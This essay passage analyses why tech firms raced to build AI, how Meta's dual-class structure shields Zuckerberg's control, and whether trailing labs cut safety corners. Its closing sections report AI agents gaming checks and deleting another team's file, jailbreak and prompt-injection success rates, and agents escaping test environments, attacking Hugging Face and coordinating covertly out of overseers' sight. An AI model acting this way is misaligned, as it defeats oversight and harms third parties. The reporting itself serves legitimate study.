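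Zuckerberg made the same point on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). He explained that a company that built too slowly could find itself "out of position" on the most important technology in history (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). He was describing a missed gain, and didn't say that Facebook or Instagram would shrink.

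Suppose that spending $200 billion raises Meta's chance of success by roughly 20 percentage points, and that the investment is worth nothing if Meta fails. To justify the spending, success must be worth at least $1 trillion more than failure. That is about 12 years of operating profit at Meta's rate in the first half of 2026, so a purely defensive motive would require a threat to most of the company.

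The stakes could be smaller if much of the money isn't at risk. Zuckerberg said on an October 2025 earnings call that in the worst case Meta would "just slow building new infrastructure" until it needed what it had (Meta, 2025). He said it would lose some money as the equipment aged, but its advertising business could use the spare equipment.

Zuckerberg sounded less certain a year later. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, reports that he recalled on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* writing checks for $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him the plan would work. When he asked Alexandr Wang if he was sure, Wang could offer only a gut feeling, according to ifeng's *扎克伯格承认AI豪赌没底* (2026). Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, adds that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in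 financial terms". So Meta's managers also worried about spending too much. The podcast came out the day Meta released Muse Wonder, when a story about a bold bet was good publicity.

### Google's search business

Google had the most obvious business to lose, search advertising. People use search engines to find answers, and a chatbot can give an answer directly, without a page of advertisements. Google declared a code red in December 2022 because it feared losing that business to chatbots.

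Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the American antitrust case over Google's search engine, wrote in 2025 that no witness at the original trial in late 2023 had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies did describe them that way. Such testimony would have helped Google at the original trial, where it was trying to show that it faced competition. Google's managers had therefore started to worry well before there was much evidence of harm.

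In May 2025, Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7 percent that day. Google replied that its total number of searches was still growing, including searches from Apple devices. Both statements could be true if people were moving from Safari to Google's own app.

Neither company was a neutral witness, since both wanted the judge to let Google keep paying Apple for its place in Safari. Evidence that chatbots already threatened Google made a ban on the payments look less necessary. On earnings calls, Google had the opposite incentive, to reassure investors that its search business was safe.

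Revenue figures are harder to slant, and they show no damage so far. Google's revenue from search and related advertising rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 17 percent higher than a year earlier (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

The threat may still have been real. Google began placing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results in 2024, and it might have lost users if it hadn't. On the July 2024 call, Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, said people found the ads around these answers helpful. Google needed a good model to write the answers, but probably not the best one in the world. The threat to search therefore better explains why Google built AI models than why it kept trying to lead.

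### Meta and other companies' platforms

Meta's advertising depends on phones whose software Apple and Google control. In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that being "constrained by what Apple will let us build on their platforms" had been a formative experience. In a passage that Siegler quotes, he said he wanted Meta to have the best AI without depending on a "competitor's closed ecosystem".

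Facebook once let other companies run apps and games inside its website. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg recalled that when people moved to phones, Apple would not allow another platform inside its own. AppleInsider reports that Meta's lawsuits and lobbying against Apple's rules have repeatedly failed.

Gruber (2024) doubted that Apple had held Meta back much. He asked which innovations Apple had blocked, and why Meta hadn't released them on Google's less restrictive Android. But the damage from one Apple policy is well documented. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which made Meta's ads less effective. Meta's finance chief at the time, David Wehner, estimated that the change would reduce Meta's 2022 sales by about $10 billion, or roughly 9 percent of that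 year's revenue.

This history may explain why Meta didn't license a model as Apple did. If people come to shop and find information through AI assistants, the company that supplies the assistant could set rules as Apple does now. Paying an annual fee to license a model wouldn't remove that danger. But the 2024 letter is a better argument for having a good model than for having the best one. Zuckerberg wrote that giving Llama away cost Meta little because its business wasn't selling access to models.

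Meta also uses AI to choose advertisements, and better targeting makes up for some of the data it lost under Apple's rules. On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) reported that improvements to its advertising models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3 percent and conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 15.7 percent. These gains came largely from models built to rank ads. In early tests, large language models, the kind Meta was trying to catch up on, raised one type of conversion on Instagram by 1 percent. The measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Meta could improve its ads a good deal without a leading chatbot.

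Li made a similar point on that call. She expected Meta's AI products to be valuable "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", while a frontier model would "unlock new markets". By her account, Meta would mostly gain new business from catching up. Yet the new lab was a large part of the spending. In October 2025 she had said the lab's computing needs were growing faster than those of the existing business.

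Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, points out that Meta's new shopping agents could disrupt its advertising, the business that pays for them. A person whose agent does the shopping sees fewer ads. Meta may prefer to cause that disruption itself before another company does, but doing so hardly fits a plan to keep the old business as it was.

### Musk and the loss of influence

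Musk's stated reasons for founding xAI had little to do with protecting a company. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and he accused OpenAI of training its models to lie. At an online event that July, he said that advanced AI was coming anyway and he could be either a spectator or a participant.

Some of Musk's behavior fits poorly with what he said. In March 2023 he registered xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up, though he could also have believed in the pause and expected nobody to agree to it.

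Musk owned other businesses that AI could affect. He bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, but xAI acquired it only in March 2025, when Colossus was already running. Tesla had its own AI researchers working on self-driving cars. When Musk founded xAI, he didn't say he was doing so to defend either company.

He said he feared a future in which people he distrusted controlled AI. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in an August 2026 essay. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote his warning that if other labs lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, replied that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit. According to PPC Land, the essay never mentioned advertising.

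A wish for influence works like the founder's private benefits in the race models. It can make a trailing lab spend more even when the lab has no business to protect.

### Losses or gains

The threat to its older businesses may have led Google to spend more, but firms didn't need such a threat to increase their spending. Alphabet and Meta had more to lose than Microsoft and Amazon, and their budgets grew faster between 2024 and 2026. Apple, which was in less danger, spent far less. But xAI, which had no older business to protect, increased its spending faster than any of them.

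The executives also talked a great deal about gains. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that "the upside is extremely high", and in July 2026 that the opportunity was "massive". On Meta's January 2026 earnings call, he was more cautious about timing and said he expected advertising to remain by far the most important source of growth for the next couple of years.

These statements can't settle the question, because each speaker had a reason to choose his words carefully. A chief executive who calls spending unavoidable is harder to blame if it fails, but telling investors that the main business is in danger could bring down the share price. The phrase "the risk of underinvesting" makes the spending sound necessary without naming a business in trouble.

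A loss and a missed gain can have the same effect on a trailing firm. In the one-step model of Aghion and colleagues, a loss of 1 per unit of time makes a trailing firm try harder than a firm that is level with its rival. If AI instead adds 1 to the profit of every firm at the frontier and nothing to a trailing firm's, drawing level is worth just as much, and both firms make the same efforts as they would with the loss.

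The result is different if most of the gain goes to the leader. If AI doubles all profits, so that a leader earns 2 and two level firms earn 1 each, a trailing firm's effort rises from 0.68 to 0.98 and a level firm's from 0.90 to 1.32, so the trailing firm still tries less hard. Large expected gains can therefore explain why every lab spends more, but they can explain why trailing labs try harder than level ones only if several labs can share the gains.

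Zuckerberg seems to have expected something in between. In October 2025 he said that the company best at a given capability would get much of the value of that capability, but he doubted that one company would be best at all of them.

To tell whether firms feared a loss or wanted a gain, researchers would need to see how the firms behave when only the possible loss or only the possible gain changes.

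| What happens | A firm that fears a loss | A firm that expects a gain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm has no older business to protect | Stays out | Enters | xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot entered |
| The older business turns out to be safe | Slows its spending | Keeps spending | Search grew 17% and Alphabet raised its budget |
| A rival offers a cheap, secure license | Buys it | Keeps building | Apple bought one from Google; Meta kept building |
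| New AI products earn little | Keeps spending if the old business still needs protection | Cuts back | Too early to tell |

The evidence so far leans toward gains as the motive, particularly for xAI. Google is harder to judge because its search business may be safe only as a result of its spending. But when it reported the 17 percent rise in search revenue, it also reported an 82 percent rise in cloud revenue, so it had a profitable reason to build that was unrelated to defending search.

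Documents from before the spending began would be better evidence than executives' later statements. Paul Maritz's warning about Netscape, for example, came before Microsoft had released its browser. The equivalent for Meta would be the forecasts that Li and Zuckerberg discussed in 2025, especially if those forecasts compared advertising revenue with and without a frontier model.

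## Founder control over the decision to keep spending

Meta's other shareholders couldn't have outvoted Zuckerberg. He owns about 13.4 percent of the company but controls about 60.6 percent of the votes (Gerut 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Page and Brin together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes, with a much smaller share of its stock. Neither has a majority alone, so they have to vote together to outvote the other shareholders. Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's shares and 79 percent of its votes before it merged with xAI and sold shares to the public.

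Founder control could lead a trailing firm to spend more, or it could leave the amount unchanged but make the firm slower to stop after bad results.

### How a small stake can carry a majority

Dual-class shares give founders a larger share of the votes than of the company. At Meta, Class A shares carry one vote each, while the Class B shares that make up most of Zuckerberg's holding carry ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 13 of them, each with ten votes, while the rest carry one vote each. The founder has 130 votes and everyone else has 87, so the founder has 60 percent of the votes. Under this arrangement, a founder who owns more than one eleventh of the company has a majority of the votes.

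The founder's margin depends on how many ordinary shares there are. If the company buys back 10 of them, the founder's share of the votes rises to 63 percent. If it sells 43 new ones instead, the founder has exactly half the votes and loses the majority.

Gerut reports that buybacks helped raise Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 53.7 percent in 2013 to its present level. Meta has gone four quarters without a buyback, while it keeps issuing ordinary shares to employees. Its AI spending weakens his control because it uses up the cash that once paid for buybacks and creates a need to sell stock.

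### Meta's non-voting shares

In May 2026, Meta's managers showed the board forecasts that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told a committee of independent directors he wouldn't support a large sale of stock that reduced his voting power. After eight months and 33 committee meetings, the two sides settled on a new class of non-voting stock, Class C. Each shareholder would receive one Class C share for every share they already held. Meta could then sell more Class C shares, or use them to pay employees, without reducing anyone's voting power.

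Other shareholders had no say in the plan. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) states that Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1 percent of the votes, approved it in writing on October 20, and that Meta would hold no shareholder meeting about it. Meta had dropped a similar plan in 2017, when the company was worth about $500 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Meta财报炸场，AI助手六周狂揽千万用户* (2026).

Zuckerberg's majority wasn't in immediate danger. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost it. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the committee also found he was "not on the verge of losing voting control". But he had promised to fund his charity with Meta stock, and California voters were about to decide on a wealth tax that could cost him $12 billion. Selling Class B shares to pay the tax would have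 lowered his share of the votes by about two percentage points.

Six days after Zuckerberg's companies approved the plan, Meta announced a $95 billion stock offering. It soon raised the offering to $97.5 billion, including $25 billion of Class A shares at $625 each, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). Another $12.5 billion was to come from preferred stock that later converts into common stock. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, put the non-voting part at about $60 billion.

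Based on the vote totals in Meta's filing, the 40 million new Class A shares would reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 60.6 to about 60.2 percent. If Meta also sold the $60 billion of non-voting shares as Class A shares, he would still have about 59 percent. Making those shares non-voting would therefore matter more to his control over a long series of offerings than in this one.

### What Zuckerberg asked for and what he got

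In August, Zuckerberg asked for a pay package and 20 non-voting Class C shares for every existing share. Dina (2026) reports in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that the committee called this "excessive". If he had been free to sell all the new shares, he could have sold about 95 percent of his investment in Meta without losing any votes. The committee offered a dividend that would cover his wealth tax bill and that Meta would pay only if the tax passed.

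Zuckerberg had bargaining power beyond his votes. In September he told the committee that he would soon have to start moving out of California to avoid the tax. The directors had already called it "crucial" that he stay close to Meta's managers and its new AI lab, Gioino reports. At one point they discussed resigning. In the final agreement, he got one new share for each old one and promised to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

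According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg can sell one fifth of his Class C shares from the start without giving up any votes. He can generally sell the rest only if he gives up the votes of an equal number of his other shares, but each quarter he stays in a full-time leadership role, another 2.5 percent of the original total is freed from this condition. If he stays for 32 quarters, or eight years, all of them will be free. If Class C shares are worth the same as his other shares, he could then sell half of his 13.4 percent stake and keep all his votes.

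A smaller stake would weaken the founder's financial reason to stop a failing project. Suppose continuing one would cost shareholders $50 billion, and the founder would accept a personal loss of up to $5 billion to keep competing. With a 13.4 percent stake, he would lose $6.7 billion by continuing, so he would stop. If his stake were 6.7 percent, he would lose about $3.4 billion and would continue. The same private benefit is therefore a greater risk to other shareholders when the founder's stake is smaller.

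Shareholders sued the day after Meta announced the offering. They accused Zuckerberg of "bullying" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares, and argued that its three members weren't independent of him. A Delaware court has since combined ten such lawsuits into one case. In its defense, Meta points to the committee's recommendation and the board's unanimous approval. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta* (Scott, 2026) reports that the company has agreed not to issue the Class C shares for now, and that a trial is due in April 2027. The same court has already blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the control of the founders of the internet company Cloudflare, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

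The committee argued that Meta should raise money before Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had absorbed what investors could offer, so delay could be expensive. If the court blocks the plan, Meta can still borrow or sell ordinary shares, but Zuckerberg would have to accept fewer votes in exchange for more computing. If he refuses, founder control would reduce Meta's catch-up spending. People who expect a controlling founder to spend more usually overlook this possibility.

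### Votes that can't change the outcome

Shareholders regularly propose ending Meta's dual-class structure. Meta's board opposed such a proposal at the May 2026 annual meeting, arguing in Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026) that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Zuckerberg holds 60.6 percent of the votes, so he can defeat any of these proposals alone.

Meta's published vote totals make opposition among other shareholders look weaker than it is. If Zuckerberg votes against a proposal, it can get at most 39.4 percent of the vote. A proposal that gets 30 percent therefore has the support of about three quarters of the votes he doesn't control. In 2019, Business Insider reported that more than four fifths of outside votes had favored ending the dual-class structure. Another proposal in 2026 asked Meta to publish results separately for each class of shares,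 which would show the split, but the board also opposed it.

### Virtual reality as a precedent

Meta's virtual reality business shows how long Zuckerberg will keep funding a project that loses money. The table compares the business's operating losses with Meta's total capital expenditure, using figures in billions of dollars from company reports and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | 2027 (expected) |
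|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Labs' operating loss | 13.7 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18–19 | about 15 |
| Meta's capital expenditure | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | – |

In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. He asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20 percent, cut capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's name for a world of connected virtual spaces. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter that week after it reported poor results.

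Zuckerberg partly gave way to investors. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, and its capital expenditure fell in 2023. But Reality Labs' losses rose that year and in each of the next two. Investors could apparently make him cut costs but not give up a project he believed in.

Reality Labs accounted for 18 percent of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Social Media Today put total spending on the metaverse at more than $80 billion, but noted that Meta later moved much of the work to other projects, so the company didn't lose all of that money. Meta cut back only when Zuckerberg wanted the money for AI. Even the smaller loss planned for 2027 is larger than the 2022 loss that Gerstner objected to.

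This is good evidence that Zuckerberg can persist through years of losses and protest. It is weaker evidence about how he responds to being behind, because Meta was already the leading seller of virtual reality headsets. In virtual reality he was waiting for a market to appear, while in AI he is chasing rivals who already have customers.

### Brin's return to Google

Brin and Page gave up their management jobs at Alphabet in December 2019. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers asked them for help, and The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the two had reviewed the company's AI plans. Brin then began working regularly with the researchers building Gemini. In a memo in February 2025, he urged them to be in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity.

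Brin's influence came from more than his votes. Many employees probably listened to him because he had co-founded the company and could discuss the technical work. A famous founder with few votes might have had a similar effect. But Brin's votes meant that Pichai could take risks with the founders' support and little fear that other shareholders would overrule him.

Alphabet's budget barely grew in the year Brin returned, so the timing isn't evidence that the founders forced Google to spend. His return, like the merger of Google's research groups, added effort that doesn't appear in a budget.

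### Studies of founder-led and dual-class firms

Research on other companies partly supports both admirers and critics of founder control. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that the founder was still chief executive at 11 percent of the large American companies it studied. These companies had higher research and capital spending than those run by later chief executives. From 1993 to 2002, their shares earned 8.3 percentage points a year more than comparable investments, or 4.4 points after adjusting for differences between the companies.

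*Founder CEOs and Innovation* (Lee, Kim and Bae, 2016) found that S&P 500 companies run by their founders produced about 31 percent more patents than those run by other CEOs, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it.

Selection could explain part of these results. A founder who does badly is more likely to lose the job or the company, so the founders still in charge of large firms are mostly the successful ones. The studies also look at who runs a company, not who controls its votes. Jensen Huang, for example, has led Nvidia since he co-founded it, but he holds far less than a majority of its votes.

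In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied voting control more directly by comparing American dual-class firms by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. Where the gap was wider, managers more often made acquisitions that reduced the company's value, and capital expenditure added less to shareholders' wealth. Investors also valued the company's cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it.

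These findings are compatible, because a talented founder can raise a company's value while unchecked control lowers it. The second finding is more worrying for Meta, because the gap between Zuckerberg's votes and his stake is already 47 percentage points and the Class C plan would let it widen. Still, both findings are averages across many industries, so they can't show whether Meta's data centers are a mistake.

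### Spending without a controlling founder

Amazon and Microsoft both expect to spend more than Meta in 2026, and neither has a founder with a majority of the votes. Founder control therefore isn't necessary for spending on this scale, but Amazon and Microsoft have cloud businesses that make the spending less risky for them than it was for Meta when Meta began.

Founder control might matter more after a failure, but the evidence is mixed. Microsoft has stayed in search without a controlling founder, while Google closed its social network even though Page and Brin had the votes to keep it open. Whether a company persists seems to depend at least as much on the cost of continuing and on how else the business is useful to the company.

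Microsoft and Meta differ more clearly in who can end a losing project. At Microsoft, a new chief executive wrote off the phone business. Meta's other shareholders can't replace Zuckerberg, because he can elect the whole board. A losing project at Meta therefore ends when he changes his mind, as he did about virtual reality, or when lenders and buyers of new shares refuse to fund it.

A controlling founder can also retreat quickly. Musk had enough votes at SpaceX to keep every chip for Grok, but he chose to rent many of them to rivals.

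## Safety practice at labs that were catching up

A lab that is behind can speed up without spending more if it takes less care. For example, it might shorten the tests before a release or accept risks it used to avoid. Like Google's merger of its research groups, this wouldn't show up in a budget.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

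The results depend on what the teams know. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2.

If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster if it wins, while a team with a capability of 1.5 accepts a 25 percent chance. Weaker teams take more risk because low safety hurts a team only if it wins, and weak teams seldom win. In the model, their risks do no harm when a stronger team is in the race, because the stronger team still wins (here by 0.75 to 0.25).

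When both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by d, the follower can win against a leader with safety level s only by choosing a level just below s − d, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by cutting safety to win only if s is above d/e. The leader sets its safety at d/e, the highest level the follower has no reason to undercut, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.8 if its lead is 0.8, but only 0.1 if its lead is 0.1.

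| What the teams know | Who takes risks | Chance of disaster (enmity 1) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | Weaker teams most | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | A leader with a close rival | 42% | 23% |

AI labs can test each other's released models, so the last case is probably closest to their situation. There, the danger comes from a close race, not from one team being far behind. A trailing lab that spends enough to become competitive again makes the leader less careful. Only the winner's AI matters in this model, but real labs release their AI even when they come second, so a careless trailing lab can do harm without taking the lead.

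### Google's risk tolerance after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, Google had let only a small number of people use its own chatbot, LaMDA. Companies were cautious about releasing chatbots because the systems can make false or bigoted statements. In January 2023, The New York Times reported a change at Google, based on a slide presentation and interviews with people who knew the plans, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted. Google made accuracy and safety priorities for a search engine with chatbot features. It had a "lower bar" for some other products, where it would try to limit hate speech, dangerous content and misinformation rather than prevent them.

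The Times also reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google used a fast-track process called Green Lane to push the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Six current and former Google and Meta employees described similar pressure in another article, which Kowatek reposted. One said Meta staff had shared memos urging faster approval of AI products.

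This is fairly direct evidence that a company accepted more risk after a rival moved ahead, because Google changed its approach within weeks. But the slides show only what Google planned, so they don't establish which checks it later skipped. The risks they covered were also mostly offensive or false text rather than catastrophes. ChatGPT had already shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, which could have made Google less cautious even if it had not been behind OpenAI.

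### Late safety reports in 2025

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new AI model, describing how they tested the model and its known dangers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. The company called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short report about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that the report gave little detail.

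xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published its model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public couldn't see the results in the meantime. Both companies had signed commitments in Seoul in May 2024 that included being open about how they handle such risks.

Neither lab was far behind when it did this, since both models were at or near the frontier. That fits the version of the race model in which close races are the dangerous ones. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 also fits. OpenAI published no system card for it, on the ground that it wasn't a frontier model. Google was much further behind in December 2023, yet on the day it announced Gemini 1.0 it published a technical report that covered safety. Four releases are too few to establish a pattern, and a lab can test a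 model on time but report the results late.

### Meta's risk reports

Meta's safety documents became broader after it fell behind. Its first framework for frontier models, from early 2025, covered only deliberate misuse, and the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized it for leaving out other risks. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a more rigorous version in April 2026, the day Muse Spark came out. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covered the risk of humans losing control of the model as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks.

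Three months later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and dated its evaluation report the same day (Meta, 2026). Meta found that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control.

Meta released Muse Wonder in October with a model card and promised a full report "soon". *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta had less documentation ready on release day than in July, when it was further from the top of the Artificial Analysis index. It may have been in a hurry, or it may have had more tests to write up.

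Meta also seems to have held back its Muse agent. Forkast reports that Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, said the company had delayed an April 2026 release to improve security. Meta launched the agent in September. About five months is a long delay for a company trying to catch up, so if the account is right, Meta didn't always put speed first. Forkast also reports that technical and security incidents inside Meta rose 40 percent in a year.

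### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the seven companies that also appear in Epoch's September comparison.

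| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Points behind on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 0.8 |
| Google | C | C | 2.01 | 5.4 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 7.3 |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | 7.3 |

The two leading labs have the best safety scores, but a lab's position explains little of the difference among the others. The five trailing labs had nearly equal scores on Epoch's index, yet Google's safety score was more than four times DeepSeek's. Company culture is a likely reason. Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, already had the top grade in 2024, a C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI's reasoning models were ahead of Anthropic's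 at the time, so Anthropic earned that grade as a trailing lab.

The index measures published policies and disclosure more than what happens inside a company. One of its indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some said that whether they paused would depend on their competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a close rival would behave this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied. Since two leaders and two trailing labs all weakened or dropped their promises, being behind can't be the main cause.

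### How often agents cheat

Test results depend less on what a company chooses to publish. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, either by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

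| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Haste at other labs could plausibly cause such a difference. Labs train agents by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and an agent can learn to exploit any loophole in a check. A lab in a hurry may not take the time to find these loopholes.

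But Google built both the worst model in the table and one of the better ones. Claude Opus 5, which ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in August, cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, which has never led. So a model's generation seems to matter as well as its developer's position. The estimates are also rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rate as Fable 5.2, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the difference between Fable 5.2 and Neon may be chance. The difference between either of them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance.

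On other tests, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but they did worse than OpenAI's at refusing help with chemical weapons. Attackers got past the safeguards on Google's Neon in 5.7 percent of attempts and those on OpenAI's Astra in 1.4 percent. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

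Earlier tests found that the leading labs' models cheated fairly often too. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to flag rule-breaking by agents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases. The institute's tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates can't show whether the leaders improved.

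### Serious incidents at the leading labs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from test environments meant to be secure. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents using both labs' models took unauthorized actions online.

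These incidents show that leading labs can supervise their models badly. They are a poor way to compare how careful labs are, because a weaker agent under equally poor supervision might not have escaped.

### The same lab before and after falling behind

A better test is to follow one lab as its position changes, since its culture probably changes more slowly than its rank. Google is the most useful case. Gemini 3 Pro had just taken first place on Epoch's index when Google received its C in the winter of 2025. By the summer edition, Google was well behind and its grade was still a C.

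Meta's safety grade was already failing in 2024, before Llama 4, and it rose twice while Meta was furthest behind. OpenAI's grade slipped while it was at or near the front. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F as Grok lost ground, as one would expect if falling behind made labs careless. But xAI started out behind, so there is no earlier period when it was an established leader to compare with.

The grades aren't fully comparable over time. In 2026 the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could change a company's grade even if its practices stayed the same. Companies also published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. That may account for much of Meta's improvement, although xAI also published a fuller framework and its grade still fell.

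Apart from the slides about Google in 2023, there is little public information about how labs changed their internal checks after falling behind. A more useful measure would be the time between finishing a model's training and releasing it, which limits how long a lab can test the finished model. For GPT-4 this was about seven months, when no rival had released anything as good. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of that size lets a lab take more care. Comparable dates for Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder would show whether Google and Meta left themselves nearly as much time.
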